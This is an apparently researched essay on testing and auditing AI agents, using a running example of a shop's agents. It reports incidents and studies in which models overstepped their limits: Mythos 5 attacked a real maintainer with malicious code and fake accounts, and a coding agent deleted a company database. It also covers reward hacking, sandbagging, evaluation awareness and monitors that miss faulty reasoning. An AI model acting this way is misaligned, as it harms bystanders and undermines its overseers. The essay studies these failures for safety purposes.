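Deployment simulation is a form of pre-deployment analysis that can expose some failures before they reach anyone. OpenAI found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced the behaviour. But the method works only because an earlier model has already had real users. Supporters of iterative deployment can therefore count it as a benefit of past releases, while opponents can reply that the next release need not be as much of an experiment.

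Replaying past work helps least when an agent gets a permission that no earlier agent had, which is also where the two sides disagree most. The shop has no record of an agent writing to new contacts overnight, so it has nothing to replay. It does have 3,000 customer emails, with drafts that an agent wrote and employees checked. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the shop can give the new model the same emails and compare its drafts with the old ones. This could shorten the return to the draft stage.

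### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, obtained some of the best evidence on sandbox tests by accident. In July 2026 it was testing the cyber skills of Claude Mythos 5, the more restricted form of Anthropic's model. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. When its attempts failed, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

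The test network was simulated, but AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did for such tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It had also switched off the cyber safeguards that come with the generally released version of Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The deliberate internet access distinguishes this incident from the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents found their own way out, and from tests by Anthropic and Meta that were connected to the internet by mistake. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, drew this distinction in Scientific American.

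During the test, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked because it mistakenly believed this, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident. They took the summary of the model's earlier work from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it directly about its target.

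The added statements changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it usually stopped, but it continued in three of 25 runs.

The researchers suspect what they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whichever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. In 12% of its answers, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it had been released in June of that year. The researchers found no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real. Their evidence for this explanation is indirect, since they had no detailed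 information about how Anthropic trained the model.

The replays cast doubt on a common and easy kind of test, in which developers ask a model what it would do. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. For some of them, the gap between answer and behaviour largely disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends on the question. Even so, a shop that asks its agent whether it would ever email the customer list to a stranger learns little about what the agent will do 200 steps into a difficult task.

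### How other models behaved

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated cyber challenges to test whether the behaviour was limited to one model or one incident. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

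| Model | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
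| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two rows show that models with different policies can have the same clean record. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult. Anyone who looked only at the scores would rate the two models equally, though GPT-5.5 might behave worse once an attack became easier. OpenAI's later and more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tried to do so more often.

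The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic may have made them better aligned, or they may have become better at recognising tests of alignment. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't determine how much each contributed to the improvement. Researchers could investigate this by giving the same models tests they can't recognise and seeing whether the improvement remains.

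Astra's result has the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that its tools' replies were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. A model may therefore behave better than it would in use if it thinks it is being tested, and worse if it thinks its surroundings are fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model calls its surroundings simulated, because models also say this about real ones. They cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this happens in its internal traffic. At that rate, a company with 50,000 runs a day would have 380 in which the agent treated real work as a simulation.

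AISI's test ranked Astra below GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's own test based on the Hugging Face incident had ranked them the other way round. The tests differed in their tasks, their temptations and probably in how real they seemed to Astra. Each result may be accurate for the situations tested, but neither shows how often Astra exceeds its instructions in general.

### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own replays on the same day as AISI's study. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that, in replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Both investigations therefore found Mythos 5 much more prone to this behaviour than most of the models they compared it with.

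Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It still considered the behaviour important, because the underlying failures aren't necessarily specific to cyber tests. But Järviniemi and colleagues describe a separate incident in which one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed similar conduct, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A grader in a sandbox could make the same mistake and record a failure as a success.

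A closed sandbox might have prevented the July incident, and might still have revealed the tendency behind it. AISI reproduced the behaviour in simulation many times once it knew what to look for, which supports the view that developers can learn a lot without exposing the public to an agent. But AISI wrote its 100 scenarios only after a model had done something similar to a real person, which supports OpenAI's claim that testers don't think of every situation in advance.

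### What a clean result permits

A safety claim that depends on several things being true can't be more certain than the least certain of them. Suppose the shop wants to conclude from sandbox tests that an agent can safely work alone. It is 99% sure that it has done enough runs, 95% sure that its grader detects failures, 90% sure that the tasks resemble the real work and 60% sure that the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The conclusion depends on all four, and the shop can't be more than 60% sure that all four are true. Another 10,000 runs would raise only the first figure, which is already 99%.

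A failed test is easier to interpret than a clean one, because a single serious error proves that the agent can make it, and the shop can try to find out why. If the agent completes *n* test tasks without a serious error, its rate of serious errors is probably below 3/*n*. This limit applies only to the same version of the agent, with the same tools and on similar tasks, and only if the agent didn't treat the test differently from real work. For the shop's 500 tasks, the limit is 0.6%, or three serious errors in 500 real emails. The shop can accept that risk while employees check every draft before it goes out. To let the agent send emails overnight, the shop would need better evidence about the weakest of these assumptions, which it might get by replaying its own old emails or examining the model's internal workings.

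## What interpretability audits and safety cases can establish

The shop was only 60% sure that its agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and more test runs won't raise that figure. An interpretability audit might, because it also examines the model's internals. Even a thorough audit can't settle whether the shop should let the agent publish repairs overnight, because that also depends on what the agent could break and how much loss the shop can bear. A safety case is the argument that combines these considerations, and an audit is one piece of evidence for it.

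### How an audit looks for a hidden goal

Suppose again that the shop's coding agent learned to make the automatic checks pass instead of charging the right tax, and that its test results look fine. An auditor who doesn't know about this goal starts by examining what the model represents internally as it works.

A language model computes long lists of unlabeled numbers, called activations, at each of its layers for every word or word fragment it processes. Researchers often interpret these lists with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. One feature might respond to tax law and another to software checks. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each model 50 general questions and collected the 50 most active features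 at each word fragment. They discarded the fragments where the features had no common theme, because those probably reflected noise.

The auditor can use the features to form hypotheses to test. If features about checks are unusually active whenever the agent writes tax code, the agent may care more about passing the checks than about calculating the tax correctly, or it may just be thinking about the checks as a careful engineer would.

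The auditor can use a probe to track whether the agent is representing the goal of satisfying the checks during a long task. A probe is a simple formula that estimates whether a concept is present in a model's activations. To build one, the auditor collects activations from some runs where the agent is told to satisfy the checks at any cost, and from others where it is told to get the tax right. Training then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score *w* · *h* + *b* high for the first set of runs and low for the second, where *h* is the list of activations. A high score during ordinary work suggests that the agent is representing the goal of satisfying the checks, but it doesn't show that this representation affects the code.

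To find that out, the auditor changes the signal and watches the agent's behaviour. The difference between the average activations in the two sets of runs gives a direction *v*, called a steering vector. While the agent works, the auditor replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*. A positive α strengthens the signal and a negative one weakens it. The auditor might weaken the signal and ask for tax repairs that no check covers. If the repairs improve, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the signal probably contributed to the bad repairs. The auditor would still want to see the unaltered agent misbehave in a situation where the hypothesis predicts it will.

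Auditors can use the same method to suppress evaluation awareness. They find the direction that separates tests from real work and weaken it while the agent takes its tests. If serious errors rise from none in 500 tasks to 30, the agent's clean record may have depended on recognising the tests. But the direction may also represent a more general suspicion that something is wrong, and weakening it may just have made the agent careless. If the errors stay at zero, the auditor still has to consider whether the agent could recognise tests by some other signal.

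### Tests on models with planted goals

Nobody can measure how often audits succeed on ordinary models, because nobody knows which of those models have hidden goals. Researchers therefore plant a goal in a model and ask auditors who haven't been told the goal to find it.

In an experiment of this kind that Anthropic published in 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model), then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that searched for the objective found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because three successes in four attempts fit a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99% at the 95% confidence level. The same teams can't repeat the search because they now know what the objective is.

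Sheshadri and colleagues got around this by replacing the human auditors with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and giving it many more models to examine. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3, an open model. Some of these models flattered users, one group subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another wrote the expected answers to a programming test into its code and presented this as a real solution.

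The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a stronger method that also penalised confessions. This gave four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs the investigator also had one extra tool. It ended each run by making ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

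| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The investigator only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A helper model writes many passages for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The model writes what a user might say, in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The helper chooses the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
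| Petri transcripts | The investigator reads conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A steering vector pushes the model towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. Interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points.

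Sparse autoencoder features can guide an audit, as they did for one of the models that criticised AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator identified this behaviour in only one of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the behaviour in eight of 16 runs. But text completion with a helper worked in 15 of 16, so the investigator hadn't needed to examine the model's internals.

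In another case, the investigator had the right evidence but didn't know how to use it. On the models that wrote test answers into their code, which resemble the shop's check-passing agent, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming-contest problems. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested whether the model was faking its solutions. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it had a limited budget for each investigation. A more capable investigator might have made the connection.

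Sheshadri and colleagues also found that steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. A confession therefore isn't proof of a hidden goal. The benchmark can't measure how common such false alarms are, because all 56 models have something to find. The scoring is also generous, because a real auditor who made ten guesses would have nobody to tell them which one was right.

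### Audits of real models

Developers now report audits in the system cards for new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Anthropic used a model to grade 1,000 randomly chosen records from tests of dangerous capabilities. thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this relies on a sandbagging model writing down what it is doing. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it.

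Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.6 was hiding messages in the wording of its written reasoning. Anthropic trained on paraphrased versions of that reasoning, which would have destroyed any code that depended on exact words, and performance didn't drop. thezvi points out that the test used mathematics problems, where a model has nothing to hide. The result is good evidence that the model didn't need a code to do mathematics, but much weaker evidence about what it would do while concealing sabotage.

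The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a test of auditors on an ordinary model, and it missed the reckless behaviour that staff saw later. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi thinks a model would have to be much smarter to disguise a severe problem from so many different tests. But he also thinks a model could pass them all with fairly simple strategies if training happened to produce those strategies without anyone noticing, and he says Anthropic's test with a deliberately misaligned model confirms this.

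In the same post, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky comparing the model to the cleverest candidate in imperial China's civil service examinations, who would write superb essays on Confucian ethics whatever he believed. Yudkowsky argues that predicting what an examiner wants is a matter of ability. He thinks an audit of the model's internals would have to determine its preferences, and that interpretability can't yet identify even preferences as simple as a thermostat's.

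### What a clean audit leaves

Suppose 10% of agents like the shop's have a hidden bad goal, and an audit detects 70% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 agents, 100 have a bad goal, and the audit misses 30 of them. Of the 900 without one, 855 pass. So 885 agents pass in total, and 30 of them, or about 3.4%, have a bad goal.

In general, if *h* is the share of agents with a hidden goal, *d* the share of those that the audit catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

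P(hidden goal | clean audit) = *h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)]

The audit has cut the risk to about a third of what it was, which is useful but far from proof of safety. A failed audit doesn't prove danger either, because only 70 of the 115 agents it flags, or 61%, have a bad goal.

Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase the risk remaining after a clean audit only from 3.4% to 4%. The detection rate matters much more, and the AuditBench results show how widely it might vary.

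| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Risk after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | AuditBench's best tool on its easiest models | 1.5% |
| 70% | The assumption above | 3.4% |
| 58% | AuditBench's best tool on all models | 4.7% |
| 22% | The average of all tools on AuditBench's hardest models | 8.3% |
| 5% | An audit that accuses good and bad agents equally often | 10% |

These rates are rough stand-ins, since naming a planted behaviour within ten guesses isn't the same as raising a correct alarm. The 70% in the calculation is more likely to mislead people than the 10%, because it looks like a measurement while the 10% is obviously a guess. At best, researchers have measured the 70% on models with planted goals, and nobody knows whether it applies to goals that arise by accident in ordinary training.

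Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that develop gradually over months of training on many tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the kind of narrow training they used changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. A goal that develops gradually may be spread across more of them. The auditors in these experiments also know there is something to find, so they keep looking, while the auditor of a real agent has to decide when to stop without knowing this.

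The error could also go the other way, because an accidental goal that the model doesn't try to hide might be easier to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, whereas OpenAI's long-running model stated openly that it was avoiding a check. Until researchers have examined many accidental goals that they later confirmed by other means, a developer should calculate the remaining risk under several assumed detection rates and see whether its decision changes.

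The remaining risk also depends on what the developer does after a failed audit. Suppose it retrains all 115 flagged agents until they pass. If retraining removes half of the 70 real goals and hides the other half, then all 1,000 agents have passed the audit, but 65 still have a bad goal. The remaining risk is 6.5%, almost twice the original figure.

Nate Soares complained that Anthropic had trained away the visible signs of a problem in Mythos Preview and then called the model its best-aligned, when it should have stopped to find the cause. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that he doesn't consider current alignment meaningless, though he had hoped readers of the system card would conclude that the safety processes of 2026 were not promising for superintelligence. A developer can avoid part of the problem Soares describes by reserving some audit methods for a single use on the finished model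 and never training against their results.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a claim, evidence, an argument and objections. The claim is that a particular system is safe for a stated use and period, by a stated standard. The evidence consists of facts such as test results and audit findings. The argument is the reasoning for why those facts, if true, support the claim. The objections are the best reasons to doubt each step, with any answers the developer has.

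The shop might claim that, for the next three months, version 4 of the coding agent can publish checkout repairs overnight with an expected loss of less than $5,000.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| One bad repair costs at most $3,000 | The shop takes at most 60 orders a night, at about $50 each, and can refund them | The agent may find a password that lets it change more than the checkout page |
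| The agent makes a serious mistake in at most 0.6% of repairs | 500 sandbox repairs without a serious mistake | Repairs at night may be harder than the sandbox ones |
| The chance of a hidden goal is about 3.4% | A clean audit | The audit may catch far fewer than 70% of hidden goals |
| The shop will notice if the agent changes | The supplier has agreed to announce new versions | The supplier may consider some changes too small to announce |

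The agent makes two repairs a night, or about 180 in three months. At the highest error rate that the tests allow, about one of these will contain a serious mistake, for an expected loss of $3,240. The shop estimates that an agent with a hidden goal would cost it $30,000, because it would leave many faults that the checks don't detect. A 3.4% chance of that adds $1,020 to the expected loss. The total is $4,260, so the claim holds.

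But if the audit catches only 22% of hidden goals, the chance of one is 8.3%, the expected loss rises to about $5,700, and the claim fails. The shop has learned by writing the argument down that its decision depends on the audit's detection rate, the number it knows least about. It could look for a better audit, publish fewer repairs, or decide that it can afford to lose another $700.

The objection about the password is more serious. If it is right, a bad repair could cost far more than $3,000, and none of the other figures would matter. The shop should test whether the agent can reach any passwords before it pays to refine the audit.

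### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

Arguments that an AI system is safe usually take one of a few forms. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, lists these forms in the order developers are likely to need them as AI becomes more powerful.

Under an argument from inability, a system is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. An early coding assistant that could barely write a working function was safe in this sense, whatever its goals. Under an argument from control, or safeguards, a system is safe because measures such as restricted permissions and monitoring would prevent it from causing a catastrophe. Under an argument from trustworthiness, a system is safe because it will behave well even though it could do great harm. Clymer and colleagues add deference, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned their trust.

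The shop's case combines several of these arguments. It relies on safeguards to limit the cost of a bad repair, and on the clean audit as evidence that the agent is trustworthy. It makes no argument from inability, since the agent can clearly publish faulty code.

Inability is the easiest to show, because developers can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. But failure is only evidence of inability if the model is trying. thezvi notes of one of the Opus 4.6 tests that a model with something to hide has a reason to fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Sheshadri et al., 2025), auditors who could only question the models from outside couldn't identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose. So a developer that relies on inability may also need an interpretability audit to check that the model's failures are real.

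Arguments that a model is unable to cause harm also stop working as models improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains why arguments that safeguards would prevent the harm eventually have the same problem. Developers test safeguards by having people attack them, and assume that the AI couldn't do better than those people. That assumption becomes hard to defend once the AI is about as capable as human experts. The developer must then use evidence about the AI's goals and training to argue that it won't attack.

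Developers will therefore depend most on arguments from trustworthiness when their models are most dangerous. These arguments also need the best audits. A remaining risk of 3.4% is tolerable for a checkout page, but not for an AI that could take control of a country's power grid.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published some of the first documents that resemble safety cases for real models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic described the report as practice for future obligations and published reviews of it by other Anthropic staff and by METR.

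Anthropic's case in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 rests on three claims: its experience and the model's training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, its alignment assessment found none, and the model wasn't capable of undermining that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. The third claim supports the second, because a good assessment result means little if the model can fake it. Much of the apparent evidence of trustworthiness therefore depends on the model's limited abilities, and will weaken as models become more capable.

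Anthropic seems to have anticipated that a model might deceive its assessors. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview examined how well the model could reason without writing its thoughts down, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively, all of which such deception would require.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is longer and more elaborate. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low".

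The report's argument about misalignment has eight main claims, which together use all three kinds of argument. Anthropic argues that its models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is a small step towards asking an AI adviser, though Claude has an obvious conflict of interest.

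Anthropic bases its claim that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence: its earlier models, its attempts to create misaligned models on purpose, the training of the current models, and its alignment assessment. It judges that each line alone supports no stronger conclusion than "unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can combine to support a strong conclusion only if they are largely independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4, and each line of evidence halves them. If all four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that a misaligned model would eventually show signs of it, they may be worth little more than one. The odds would then be about 1 to 8, or 11%.

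### METR's reviews

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument for it was poor. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

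Jurkovic and colleagues' own evidence was limited too. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, although the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger that AI might greatly speed up its own development. Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a developer may need to start preparing for a risk to rise while it is still low.

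METR's agreement depends on what the models can't do, so it holds only until they become capable enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a dangerous act of sabotage would take a skilled person 64 hours, current models can reliably do tasks that take eight hours, and the length of task they can do doubles every four months. The argument from inability would last about a year. If the sabotage would really take only 16 hours, the argument would last four months. Developers have to estimate how much capability is too much, and a modest error can eliminate most of the time they expected to have.

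Reviews take time as well. Anthropic's report described its models as of July 15. METR published its review of misalignment 97 days later and its review of automated research 16 days after that. By then Anthropic had newer models, and METR's conclusions didn't automatically apply to them. One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

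### Keeping a case up to date

A dynamic safety case is one that the developer updates with data from the system's operation. For each step in the argument, the developer chooses something to measure, a result that would cast doubt on the step, and a person who must respond to that result. If the result occurs, the permission that depends on the case lapses until someone repairs the argument.

In its safety case, the shop assumed that at most 0.6% of repairs contain a serious mistake. Suppose better evidence lets it lower that limit to 0.1%, and the agent then makes 1,000 repairs. The shop would expect one serious mistake and might decide to withdraw the agent's permission after four. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of four or more is only about 2%, so the shop will rarely stop a good agent. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance is about 73%, so the shop would probably discover that its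 limit was too low, though perhaps only after several bad repairs. It could reduce the number of bad repairs by reviewing the case after every mistake.

The shop should reopen the safety case after some changes, such as a new model, a new tool or an improvement in the agent's abilities, without waiting for a mistake. If the agent starts to succeed at tasks it used to fail, the shop should check every step of the case that relied on those failures.

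Operating data is most useful for the steps about ordinary mistakes, which happen often enough to count. It provides much less evidence about whether the agent has a hidden goal that it would pursue only in rare circumstances, because the shop would see a quarter without incidents either way. The shop needs new audits for that step.

In its June progress report, METR (2026) moved toward a similar view, judging periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing each model once, at release. A periodic assessment can cover models used only inside the company and take account of what staff have learned since the last one. But the company could still train or deploy a more capable model between assessments, so some events also need to trigger a review ahead of schedule.

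### The danger of arguing for safety

Engineers in older industries have long experience of safety cases, and some of it is bad. In 2006 a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan killed all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, and that they had missed serious dangers in its design. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because anyone who sets out to show that it is safe will tend to notice the evidence in favour and explain away the rest.

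AI developers are at least as exposed to this bias, since they write the case and own most of the evidence. Anthropic's appeal to its experience with earlier models relies on the same kind of reasoning as the assumption about the Nimrod. That experience is reasonable evidence as long as the new model resembles the old ones, and it is weakest when the new model is much more capable.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that developers who don't write down their reasons are just as biased. A written case at least gives critics something to challenge. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February argument about automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and then reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make. In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed two successive versions of the Opus 4.6 report. Outsiders could hardly have done this if Anthropic had only announced that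 the risk was very low.

This reply works only if the critics are free to object and the developer has to answer them. The shop could ask an engineer who had no part in building the agent to write the objections, and pay a bonus for any that change the decision. An AI developer could do the same on a larger scale by giving outside reviewers the non-public evidence that METR had for its November review and giving up the right to block what they publish.

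## Which agent actions can be undone

The shop's safety case put the cost of a bad repair at $3,000 or less, partly because the shop can refund customers it overcharged. Supporters of iterative deployment similarly assume that early failures can be corrected, but their critics deny that this is always true. The shop therefore needs to know which of its agent's actions it could undo.

An action is reversible if someone can fully undo it in time and at acceptable cost. The same definition applies to a whole trajectory and to the release of an agent, but the answer can differ at each level. An agent may take 50 steps that are each reversible and still produce a combined result that nobody can undo. A developer may be able to switch off an agent but not retrieve anything it sent out.

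### What it takes to undo an action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring what an action changed. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

Many actions fail one of these conditions, but people can still repair their effects. Waghmare and Sufi call an action compensable if a further step, such as a refund, produces an acceptable equivalent at a known and limited cost. They call it hard to recover if the repair needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. They call it irreversible only if nobody can recall or compensate for its effects.

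Technical recovery can still come too late to spare customers from disruption. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The same command deleted the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, but then restored it, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware reported. In the meantime, PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old backup and reconstruct customer records from payments, calendars and emails, according to Botcrawl.

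Here is how the definition applies to five things the shop's agents might do.

| Action | What the shop can do afterwards | What time and cost change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a file that has a backup | Restore the file exactly | The backup may expire, and restoring it may erase newer work |
| Email a customer the wrong price | Send a correction | The shop can cancel the email during a ten-minute hold, but not after it arrives |
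| Pay an invoice twice | Ask for the money back | A regular supplier may repay within days, while a stranger may refuse |
| Send the customer list to a stranger | Warn the customers | The stranger can copy the list at once, and no later spending can ensure that every copy is gone |
| Publish an unreleased design | Take the page down | Competitors may already have read it |

The deleted file is the only one of the five that the shop can restore exactly, but restoring files can erase other people's later changes. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. A program that merged the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the other one, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

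Whether compensation undoes an agent's action depends on what harm remains for the person affected. Suppose an agent charges a customer twice and the shop refunds the extra charge a week later. The refund undoes the mistake for most customers, who lose nothing that matters, but not for one who missed a rent payment that week because the money was missing. The shop may not know whether a customer was harmed in this way, so refunded charges are harder to classify.

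Even people who study reversibility closely have trouble agreeing on how to rate it. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents use, with help from AI. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the rest listed the tool as less reversible. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as much as on the tool. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

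### Steps that are reversible only on their own

If an agent deletes a database, its operator can restore it from a backup, and if the agent deletes only the backup, the operator can make another from the database. If the agent deletes both, the data is lost, even though either deletion alone could have been undone.

An agent's later actions also build on its earlier ones. Suppose the shop's email agent falls for a scam message about a supplier's new bank account, saves the account number in its long-term notes and uses it to pay three invoices over the next month. Deleting the note won't recover the money, and to find the payments, the shop needs a log that connects each one to the note. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that the vast majority of systems had no such way to identify the decisions a bad record had affected. Rollback was the rarest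 capability it examined, and rollback of outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains part of the difficulty by distinguishing the agent's state from the world's. Software can always return an agent to an earlier state by deleting the later part of its accumulated text, but it can reverse only some of the agent's actions in the world. If the shop rolls back only the agent, the agent will have no record of an email that the customer has already read, and may send it again.

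Some developers borrow a database method that pairs every step of a long job with a step that compensates for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares these compensating steps when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. If the shop's agent had booked a van, hired a driver and promised a customer a delivery date, the system would first send the customer an apology, then cancel the driver and the van. The cancellations might cost a small fee, but the apology would not give back the day a customer had already taken off work to wait for the parcel.

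### Withdrawing a release

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model after the developer withdraws it, and can change it to remove its safeguards.

Switching off a hosted model stops its agents from taking further actions, but any data they leaked stays leaked. Switching it off also takes away a tool people have come to rely on. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. After a month with an email agent, a shop could easily go back to answering its own mail. After two years, the employee who used to do it may have left, and nobody may remember how to handle a complaint from a big customer. The off switch would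 still work, but using it would disrupt the shop far more, so the shop would be more reluctant to use it when the evidence of a problem is unclear. By answering the mail by hand one day a month, the shop would learn how disruptive it would be to withdraw the agent and would limit that disruption.

### Anthropic's count of irreversible actions

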